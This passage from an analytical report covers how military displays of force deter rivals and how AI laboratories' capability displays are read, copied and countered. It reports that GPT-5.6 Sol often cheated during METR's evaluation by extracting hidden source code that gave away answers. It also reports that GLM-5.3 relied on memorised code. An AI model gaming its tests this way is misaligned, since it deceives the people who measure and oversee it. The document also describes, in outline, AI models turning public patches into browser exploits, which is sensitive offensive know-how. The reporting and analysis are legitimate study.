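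The deployments also did not clearly improve the bargaining position of the states they supported. Those states were satisfied in 12 of the 17 naval cases (71 per cent), compared with 65 per cent of all crises. Frederick and colleagues conclude that rushing forces to a crisis can help preserve the status quo but gives the supported state little extra leverage.

A crisis can also end peacefully for reasons that have little to do with deterrence. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and Western aircraft flew in enough supplies to sustain the city. Frederick and colleagues found no sign that the Soviets planned to attack it. They think the aircraft mattered mostly because they let Washington maintain its position without escalating. The airlift neutralised the blockade, but the statistics count it as a deployment that was followed by no major fighting.

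Deterrence better explains the crisis of 1994, when Iraq threatened Kuwait again and the United States sent a large force. Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein's government took the ground troops especially seriously because it thought that they, unlike air strikes, could overthrow it.

### What crisis records leave out

A rival that believes the defender is strong and committed will often not start a crisis. The rivals that do start one have already allowed for the strength they could see. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, explained how this selection distorts the evidence.

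Suppose 100 rivals each want something from a weaker state that a stronger state will send forces to protect. Sixty are opportunists who back down when the forces arrive, and the other 40 are determined and attack anyway. If nothing suggests beforehand that the stronger state will step in, all 100 make a threat, and sending forces works 60 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the stronger state has a public alliance with the weaker one and keeps troops nearby. Fifty of the opportunists and ten of the determined rivals do not start a crisis. The other 40 do, and the forces turn back ten of them, or 25 per cent. Someone who studied only crises would conclude that the alliance and the troops had made matters worse, although they prevented 60 crises and ten attacks.

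The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the 50 opportunists make a smaller demand instead of staying at home, over something the stronger state may not care about, and still back down when the forces arrive. The success rate is now 67 per cent, even though the number of attacks has not changed.

| | Crises | Rival backs down | Rival attacks | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible protection | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
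| Visible protection, many rivals stay at home | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Visible protection, opportunists demand less | 90 | 60 | 30 | 67% |

Fearon expects a visible commitment, such as an alliance, to make crisis threats look less effective than they are. He expects visible military strength to correlate with success, but mainly because rivals avoid challenging a strong state over anything vital to it.

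Fearon tested this on 58 crises since 1885, using data collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. In each crisis, a challenger threatened one state and a defender threatened to fight to protect it. When deterrence failed, defenders were somewhat more likely to fight for allies and nearby states. But deterrence was also somewhat more likely to fail when the threatened state was an ally or nearby, as Fearon had predicted. The correlations are small. An alliance has a correlation of 0.17 with the defender's decision to fight and −0.12 with successful deterrence. Trade between the defender and the threatened state, another of Fearon's measures of commitment, did not show this reversal.

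The results for military strength are more striking. When a minor power challenged a state that a major power was protecting, the major power's threat worked in 18 of 20 crises. In other kinds of crises, threats worked less than half the time. After 1945, nuclear-armed defenders succeeded in 12 of 15 crises, and defenders without nuclear weapons succeeded in 2 of 9.

Fearon thinks minor powers were testing whether a major power cared about a distant or doubtful interest. He doubts that they repeatedly forgot how strong their opponents were until they met resistance. Only one of the 15 nuclear-armed defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine without nuclear weapons. Success against such probes is weak evidence of whether a display would stop a determined rival.

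In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) concluded that deterrent threats made during a crisis tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. Later researchers have tried to include the challenger's choice in their statistical models. Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed data from two earlier studies and showed that the chance of war need not keep rising or keep falling as many of the factors behind deterrence increase. A standard statistical model fits a single upward or downward slope, so it can miss an effect that changes direction.

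Randomly assigning who sees a display would avoid the selection problem, but no government will let a researcher do that with real aircraft carriers. Survey experiments instead randomly vary the scenarios people read and ask how their country should respond. The answers can show whether a threat makes people angry or cautious, but respondents don't have to live with the decision, and a survey can't test whether a country would spend years building a countermeasure.

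### Why RAND and the Stimson Center disagree

The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, studied more than 100 occasions since the Cold War on which the United States used its armed forces to coerce another country without going to war. Barry Blechman, one of the study's editors, described the results in Breaking Defense's *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases*. Moving new forces into the region significantly increased the chance that the adversary would back down. Neither the number of troops, ships and aircraft already there nor the type of force that moved made a difference. Blechman thinks adversaries come to treat permanent forces as "part of the woodwork".

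Frederick and colleagues also found that sending new forces during a crisis helps, at least in preventing fighting. The studies disagree about permanent forces, and selection can explain much of the disagreement. RAND examined whether disputes began at all. The Stimson cases start after a dispute has arisen in which Washington wants to coerce another country, so they leave out the disputes that permanent forces prevented. In the illustration, the alliance and the troops prevented 60 of 100 crises, but a study of the remaining 40 would miss that effect.

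The two studies also cover different periods and different kinds of success. RAND's evidence for heavy ground forces relies a good deal on Cold War Europe, which the Stimson study leaves out. Many of the Stimson cases involve compellence, such as sending carriers to the Persian Gulf to make Iran change its behaviour. Troops that make an invasion of South Korea look hopeless may do nothing to stop North Korea from testing missiles.

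Blechman's evidence therefore supports his claim about crises better than his claim that permanent deployments do little to deter rivals. He recommends replacing many of them with faster, temporary ones, but forces that set out only after a warning may arrive too late to stop a sudden seizure of territory. Frederick and colleagues cite a count of more than 100 such seizures over the past century, nearly ten times the number of cases in which states won territory through long campaigns of threats.

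### Aircraft and other cheap displays

Blechman found that the type of force made no difference, but Post (2019), in *Flying to Fail*, found that it did. She studied 210 cases of compellence and separated air, naval and land signals. Threats backed by air signals were less likely to succeed than those backed by the alternatives. Post argues that this is because aircraft put less money and fewer lives at stake, commit a government less politically, do not raise the risk of a clash and hardly change the balance of power.

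Aircraft look much better in RAND's crisis record, where one of nine cases escalated. The samples differ greatly in size, and the tasks differ too, since a rival that refrains from attacking gives up less than one that withdraws from territory it has taken. Governments may also send aircraft when they do not care enough to send anything else. If so, the use of aircraft reflects weak commitment, and sending ships to the same dispute might not work any better.

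Post's result does not settle whether military signals work by making it harder for a leader to back down or by shifting the balance of power, a question Post and Sechser raise. Air signals do little of either, so their failure fits both explanations. To separate the two, a researcher needs displays where only one of these effects is strong, such as a well-publicised exercise far from any front or a quiet reinforcement close to one. But mobilisation usually has both effects, as Slantchev points out.

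The other studies give mixed evidence on whether displays work mainly by shifting the military balance. If they did, an armoured division should have much more effect than a few bombers, but Blechman found that the type of force did not matter. RAND's contrast between heavy and light troops seems to support the idea, but heavy troops are also harder to withdraw, so they commit a government more firmly too.

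In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that volunteer soldiers, precision air power and drones let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that threatening to use it no longer shows much resolve. As evidence, she reports that American compellent threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent of the time afterwards.

Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, shows that this comparison is weak evidence. It covers only 19 cases, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. Counting them as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later rate.

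One of the three is the Jordanian crisis of September 1970. Chamberlain credits the American fleet with making Syria withdraw, but Sechser thinks the fleet was there to deter the Soviet Union and did not stop the Syrians. RAND lists the the crisis among those that escalated to full-scale war despite an American deployment. The same deployment can count as a success in one dataset and a failure in another, depending on what the researcher thinks it was for. Some researchers have tried to make these judgements less crude. The dataset in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, for example, covers 1895 to 1985 and includes compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

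The political scientist Amy Zegart took the opposite view from Chamberlain in work that included a survey of 259 foreign military officers. As Sechser summarises her argument, drones make American threats more credible because the United States can keep using them for a long time. This is plausible where a rival doubts American patience, but it assumes that the rival cannot shoot the drones down faster than the United States can replace them. Also, what an officer finds convincing on a questionnaire may not persuade a president during a crisis.

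Sechser's own explanation is that using force is still too great a burden. Before the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi fell in 2011, President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops. Qaddafi could see that the United States was willing to bomb Libya but not to occupy it. He would have learned nothing new about its willingness to occupy from a larger display of air power.

### Routine flights and provocation

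Displays can also lose their effect when a state repeats them. In *Deterring Russia and Iran*, Martini, Radin and colleagues (2023) combined statistics with expert roundtables, a review of earlier research and a case study of Ukraine. They found no statistically significant deterrent effect from short naval visits or from bomber task force missions, in which American bombers fly abroad for a limited period. Such missions might make rivals more likely to test how far they can go. Experts at the roundtables saw exercises and short deployments as important displays of capability, but thought permanent forces were better at showing commitment. They also considered the size and complexity of an exercise more important than its frequency.

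The experts' view fits the theory that displays work by giving a rival information. A large exercise can show that an army is able to move and supply several divisions at once, which a rival may have doubted. The fiftieth bomber flight along a familiar route shows only that the bombers can still fly it, and it gives the rival's radar crews more practice at tracking them.

A rival might still notice if the flights stopped or the troops left, so a routine presence may deter more than it appears to. The evidence on withdrawals is unclear. Martini and colleagues think American reductions in Europe may have contributed to the failure to deter Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014, but they do not know how much. They completed their research before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and have not revised it since.

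Some displays provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition with Russia* (Watts, Rooney and colleagues, 2022) studied Russian hostile measures short of armed conflict, such as political subversion, economic pressure and military intimidation. American forces in Europe were more consistently associated with deterrence than exercises or military agreements were, although a country that receives such forces for the first time can become a target. Exercises and similar activities were less likely to deter Russia and more likely to lead to escalation. The risk was lower when the United States held them farther from Russia and made them more predictable.

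This advice is hard to combine with Blechman's. He thinks new forces get an adversary's attention because they are not usually there, whereas Watts and colleagues want displays to be predictable so that they cause less alarm. The two approaches may suit different situations. In a crisis, a government wants its rival to notice quickly that something has changed. In ordinary times, it has more to lose from surprising a nervous rival, which may mistake an exercise for preparations to attack.

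Frederick and colleagues suggest three reasons why forces close to a rival might lead to more minor incidents. The rival may probe to see how the United States reacts, it may want to show that it is also willing to fight, or the two sides' forces may collide by accident. Deterrence can still be partly working when minor incidents rise. Heavy American forces inside an ally's borders were associated with more low-intensity disputes but fewer high-intensity ones, although many of the minor disputes came from the unusual case of Kosovo. A government might reasonably accept more threats and close passes in exchange for fewer attacks, provided it can keep the incidents from escalating.

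### Displays that the rival followed or countered

None of these results distinguishes displays that the rival shadowed, matched or neutralised from those it left alone. RAND's list of crises records which forces Washington sent, whether the crisis escalated and how the supported state fared, but not how the rival responded militarily. Its entry for the Jordanian crisis of 1970 includes a major American naval deployment, a full-scale war and a Jordanian victory, but omits the Soviet ships that had the American carriers within missile range.

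RAND also counted only deployments that came before major fighting. This rule excludes two of the best-documented cases of shadowing, the voyage of the *Enterprise* in 1971 and the naval confrontation of October 1973, because in both cases the United States sent its ships after war had begun. The rule makes sense for a study of whether displays prevent escalation, but it removes much of the evidence about how shadowing affects displays.

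RAND's yearly comparison may count shadowing as a failure of deterrence, because the list of disputes it used includes displays of force as low-intensity disputes. One example on the list is an American deployment of air defence batteries to the Korean border in 2004. If a rival sends ships to follow an American exercise, this could therefore count as a new dispute, even if the exercise has persuaded the rival not to attack anyone.

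Huth and Russett's data come closest to recording a counter-move. One of their measures, the immediate balance, compares the forces at the point of conflict just before the challenger attacks or retreats, after both sides have had time to react. In Fearon's reanalysis of all 58 crises, deterrence was more likely to succeed when this balance favoured the defender. This suggests that a challenger can weaken a display by matching it at the point of conflict. But the evidence is weak, because among the 24 crises after 1945 the correlation between the immediate balance and success was only 0.08.

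Huth and Russett also recorded whether the defender matched the challenger's military moves. Defenders that did so were more likely to succeed, which means that a challenger's display was more likely to fail when it was matched. This is the most direct statistical sign that matching works, though the defenders who matched may also have been the ones who cared most about the outcome. The correlation after 1945 was again very weak, at 0.07.

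Comparing strong and weak challengers gives rougher evidence. A minor power can rarely match a major power's forces, and major powers deterred minor ones in 18 of 20 crises. When the challenger was in the same class as the defender or a higher one, deterrence worked less than half the time. This pattern is expected if a challenger's ability to match the defender's forces undermines deterrence. Fearon would also expect it if weak challengers pick unimportant issues and strong ones do not, and the data cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

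An average can be badly misleading about a rival that is able to respond. Suppose a display cuts the chance of attack from 40 to 20 per cent when the rival has no counter, and does nothing when it has one. If a quarter of the rivals in a dataset have a counter, the average chance of attack after a display is 25 per cent. A government that used this average as a forecast would expect a display to lower its own risk by 15 points, even if its rival had a counter and the display would not lower the risk at all.

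The studies also cover different periods. Crises are usually short, so crisis data can capture shadowing and local reinforcement but seldom slower reactions. RAND's yearly comparison links forces in one year with disputes in the next. Watts and colleagues found that Russia often reacted only after a considerable delay, so a reaction may fall outside the period a researcher examines. The researcher will then count a rival as deterred when it is only waiting for its countermeasure to be ready.

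Historians could use naval and intelligence records to fill in the missing column for RAND's 21 crises. But only seven of those crises escalated, so researchers would still have few cases to compare.

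## How quickly can a rival copy or counter a displayed AI capability?

Crisis records seldom show how a rival responded to a display of capability. AI is better documented, because testers often give a new model and its competitors the same tasks and publish dated results. These results help show how long a lead lasts, though a rival may struggle to tell from them how large the lead is.

### What each kind of display tells a rival

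When a laboratory launches a model, it usually publishes *benchmark scores*, which measure how well the model did on fixed sets of tasks. Competitors can learn from a score that something is possible and roughly how well the model does it. But the laboratory chooses which scores to publish and often runs the tests itself.

An *outside evaluation* is harder to rig, although the evaluators need the laboratory's cooperation. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

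A *public product* reveals more, because competitors can buy access and test it on their own tasks. They learn most from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI can follow Z.ai's progress this way at almost no risk, but it learns little about models that Z.ai has not released.

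In a *restricted release*, a laboratory describes a model publicly but lets only selected partners use it. The American company Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build working attacks that exploit them. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page technical description of the model. Competitors could read what Mythos Preview had done but could not try it.

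The same capability can make a different impression depending on how a laboratory reveals it. *Decoding Intentions*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that deciding whether to reveal an AI capability also involves deciding how to reveal it and through which channels. Companies and governments may think differently about what a sender gives up or risks by sending a signal. The study also warns that several signals sent at once can contradict each other, and that officials may misread them if they lack the context to judge the technology.

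When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model copes with unfamiliar games. The announcement also quoted praise from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation's own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a second score of 62.7 per cent and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. A competitor who read only the announcement would have rated Astra more highly than one who read both.

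Withholding a model is weak evidence that it is powerful, because a laboratory can bluff by withholding a mediocre model and would lose fewer sales than by withholding an excellent one. Outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, however, because its partners used the model and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it. Withholding is also becoming more common, as CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) notes, so rivals have even less reason to be impressed by the decision alone.

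### Why a score is hard to read as strength

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. Software called a harness shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

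Reasoning effort, in the table, is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's preferred set-up than with maximum effort in the common one. A competitor comparing Astra with its own model needs the 62.7 per cent figure from the common set-up, where both models face the same conditions. The 99.9 per cent figure from OpenAI's set-up is a better guide to what Astra can do for OpenAI, which has no reason to use a weaker set-up when the result matters.

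A rival may be able to match part of a displayed improvement by changing its own software, without training a new model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness that Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness mattered for Sol.

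METR's test of Sol produced an even wider range. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours;
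- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, which is well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

METR considers none of its time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's Sol robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and behind Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead. A rival therefore could not tell from these estimates whether OpenAI was leading. METR concluded from other scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

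The right estimate of a model's strength depends on what the rival fears. METR normally counts cheating as failure because it wants to know whether a model can do the assigned work. A government worried about hacking might reasonably count some cheating as success, since finding hidden code and getting around a test's rules are useful skills for an attacker.

What a model can do also depends on how much its owner is willing to spend on running it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI, that models can do many tasks they otherwise couldn't when given enough computing power to think them through. A display at one level of spending may therefore understate what the same model could do in an emergency. Missile tests have no close equivalent to this problem, because buying more computing power can't double a missile's range.

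### How far behind the followers are

Researchers often measure copying by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability; an earlier estimate of its was three months. At the gain of 5 a year used earlier for revealing a secret, a four-month lead would be worth only about 1.7.

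Such averages leave out a good deal of uncertainty. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on this comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. But the plausible ranges, 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, overlap so much that it isn't certain which model ranks higher. *How far behind are open models?* adds that the first model to pass a threshold has often done so partly by luck. This could make the leader look further ahead than it is, particularly if testers run more closed models than open ones.

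The lag on hacking tasks is longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps, it was closer to a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

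Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's hacking index. That lag is near the upper end of AISI's range, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, although the two estimates use different tests.

Anthropic's own researchers, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), saw a closer match. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had now arrived. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Z.ai had reached this level a little over four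 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The technical lag was longer, since Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it.

By September OpenAI claimed that Astra had scored 100 per cent on the same benchmark, though possibly under different scoring rules. Z.ai had apparently matched Mythos Preview shortly before the leaders moved on. Whether matching an older model is good enough depends on the use. An attacker breaking into a hospital that runs old software needs only a certain level of skill, whether or not someone else has more. When both sides use AI against each other's defences, being a few months behind may matter much more, as it did for navies with fewer battleships.

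Test scores can also overstate how closely a rival has matched a capability. In June, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, tests suggested that GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into attacks and join them into a complete chain. Memorisation can inflate scores as well. When the security company Irregular hid flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also used memorised code.

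### One laboratory behind another

The best open-weight model isn't always the leader's closest competitor. One of AISI's simulations, *The Last Ones*, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

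OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon for it to have developed the model in response. Both companies must already have been working towards similar abilities, as several navies were before the *Dreadnought* appeared. When a laboratory displays a new ability, its closest rival may be about to have it too, in which case the display can hardly discourage the rival from starting work on it.

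In December 2026 AISI reported results from a harder simulation, *Zero Energy*, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a typical cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

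The result is weaker evidence about real companies than it may seem, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, if the testers underestimated the models, rivals may well have done so too, and that is when Montgomery would expect a display to matter most. AISI plans to test other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has a real lead on *Zero Energy* or was just the first to take the test.

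### Learning from a rival's answers

A public product can help a rival copy the ability it displays. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers provide worked examples that would otherwise be expensive to produce, though the developer never obtains the stronger model's parameters. The copy learns most about the subjects the developer asked about.

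In its essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using "large-scale distillation attacks" to extract American companies' innovations. It also credits the laboratories' talent and their skill at getting around American controls on chip exports, so the accusation does not establish how much of their progress comes from distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants the United States to stay ahead of them, which is reason to treat its estimate of the problem cautiously.

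According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which points to another source of its hacking ability. Z.ai could not have bought public access to Mythos Preview because Anthropic never offered it. It might still have learned from other American models, but the case suggests that withholding one model does not keep rivals from reaching a similar level.

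Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, was well behind the leading American models at building attacks, although it was better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder offered distillation as a possible explanation. This could happen because public versions of American models refuse many requests for attacks, leaving few examples to learn from. If so, a laboratory could slow the copying of a dangerous ability by restricting that ability, and still sell the rest of the model.

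### Repairing the flaws first

People who run vulnerable software can counter a model's hacking ability by fixing the flaws it would exploit. They do not need a model of their own if someone tells them what to fix. AISI calls the months before open-weight models catch up "preparation time" for defenders.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to use that time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), released when Anthropic announced the model, describes Project Glasswing, an effort to use the model to help secure the world's most critical software. Fasano and colleagues write that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a broader hope that AI developers, software companies and governments would find and fix problems before attackers had next-generation models.

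OpenAI restricted Astra less than Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. It first gave selected organisations access but planned to offer the model to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version has safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while a programme called Daybreak is meant to give defenders more help. Both companies wanted defenders to benefit first, but OpenAI relied mainly on limiting what the public could do with its model rather than on limiting who could use it, as Anthropic did.

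Once a company finds flaws in its systems, it must still repair them, and repairing most of them may not help much. Suppose there are ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being repaired in time. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. To reduce this to about 10 per cent, the company would need a 99 per cent chance of repairing each flaw. Layers of defence make the task easier. If an attack needs two steps, and five of the flaws allow the first step while the other five allow the second, an 80 per cent chance of repairing each flaw leaves the attacker a complete route only about 45 per cent of the time.

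Attackers can use a software fix to find the flaw it repairs. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 access to recent changes to the Firefox browser's code. With about $1,000 of computing power, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

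The attack worked on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October 2026, and the model needed between 12 and 48 hours for each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiments, adds that the model had to rediscover an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's protected area. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000. Chrome may be harder to attack this way, but a stronger model might succeed.

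It is unclear how much the head start achieved. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the danger from Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also notes that an attacker needs more than a working exploit to do harm. But defenders may have prevented some harm by repairing flaws during the summer. In late October, after a wave of serious flaws became public, Lambert largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it. The wave showed that many flaws had remained, but also that people were finding and repairing them.

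A general warning can prompt some defence even when nobody knows which flaw an attacker will use. After the *Zero Energy* result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Its deputy chief technology officer cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

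## Have AI demonstrations restrained rival laboratories or states so far?

British officials responded to *Zero Energy* by telling organisations to improve their defences. A rival laboratory or government would show restraint if it responded to a display by slowing its own development, holding back from using a capability it already has, or accepting limits it had previously refused. Such restraint is hard to trace to an AI display, because laboratories publish results mainly to attract customers, researchers and investors, and attach no demand to them. The United States usually tells Iran what to stop doing when it sends a carrier to the Persian Gulf, but nobody told China what to refrain from when a computer program beat its best Go player.

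### AlphaGo and DeepSeek-R1

AlphaGo, a Go program built by the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Google held the second match in the Chinese town of Wuzhen with China's Go association, although China was blocking most of Google's services at the time. Chinese authorities restricted live coverage of the match.

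About eight weeks after the AlphaGo match, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The match did not discourage China from pursuing AI, and it may have moved AI up the government's list of priorities. But it probably mattered less than people suggest when they call it China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Eight weeks is a short time to write a national plan, and China had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016. It would almost certainly have pursued the technology without the match.

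Xiao found in 2025 that Chinese military researchers had interpreted a company's system as American state power. If rivals see such systems this way, a company can signal a threat from its government even if the government never chose to make one. Schelling thought a threat also needs an assurance that it won't be carried out if the rival complies, but a company has no authority to promise how its government will behave.

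In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

American companies did not scale back. Within two weeks of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans for capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion that year, well above their 2024 levels. They had been expanding before R1, so the model did not cause all of the increase. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1 appeared, so it cannot have been a response.

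The American government's reaction is harder to interpret. It had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. That summer it allowed sales to resume. A government motivated only by fear of DeepSeek would probably not have changed course so quickly. Trade bargaining and Nvidia's interests seem to have mattered too.

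The Chinese start-up 01.AI, a competitor of DeepSeek, stopped training very large models in early 2025 and built products on DeepSeek's models instead. It had begun to pull back shortly before R1 came out, mainly because of the expense. DeepSeek's free models made this easier, since 01.AI could use them without paying to train its own. A laboratory that wants fewer competitors might therefore achieve more by giving its model away than by showing that the model is powerful, but this would also give everyone else the model's capabilities.

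### Beijing's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic does not officially offer any of its models in China. Observers there could not test Mythos Preview, but most believed what Anthropic said about it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April 2026, describes the mood in Chinese technology media as slightly grudging respect and says few people loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. The technology outlet GeekPark published an article defending the decision to withhold the model. The display had therefore largely overcome the usual problem of convincing others that a capability is real, at least among people who follow AI closely.

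Officials in Beijing were more worried. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says they were concerned that someone could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. Anthropic had chosen which defenders could use the model first, and the partners that ChinaTalk lists are mostly large American companies. That choice could look to Beijing as if the United States were repairing its own systems while keeping the means to attack China's.

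Wu Xinbo, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the concern about Anthropic was part of a wider anxiety that American AI companies might share customer data with the US government or military. This resembles Xiao's finding. But Anthropic had recently been in a public dispute with the US Department of War, and ChinaTalk says the dispute had won it sympathy in some Chinese outlets. Such a dispute may reassure journalists and programmers but not an intelligence service.

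*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, publicly named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. His article appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator, so its readers were largely officials who might be expected to strengthen Chinese defences. It put threats to political security first among six risks, ahead of hacking. A minister of state security also has reasons to stress foreign dangers whatever he thinks of a particular model.

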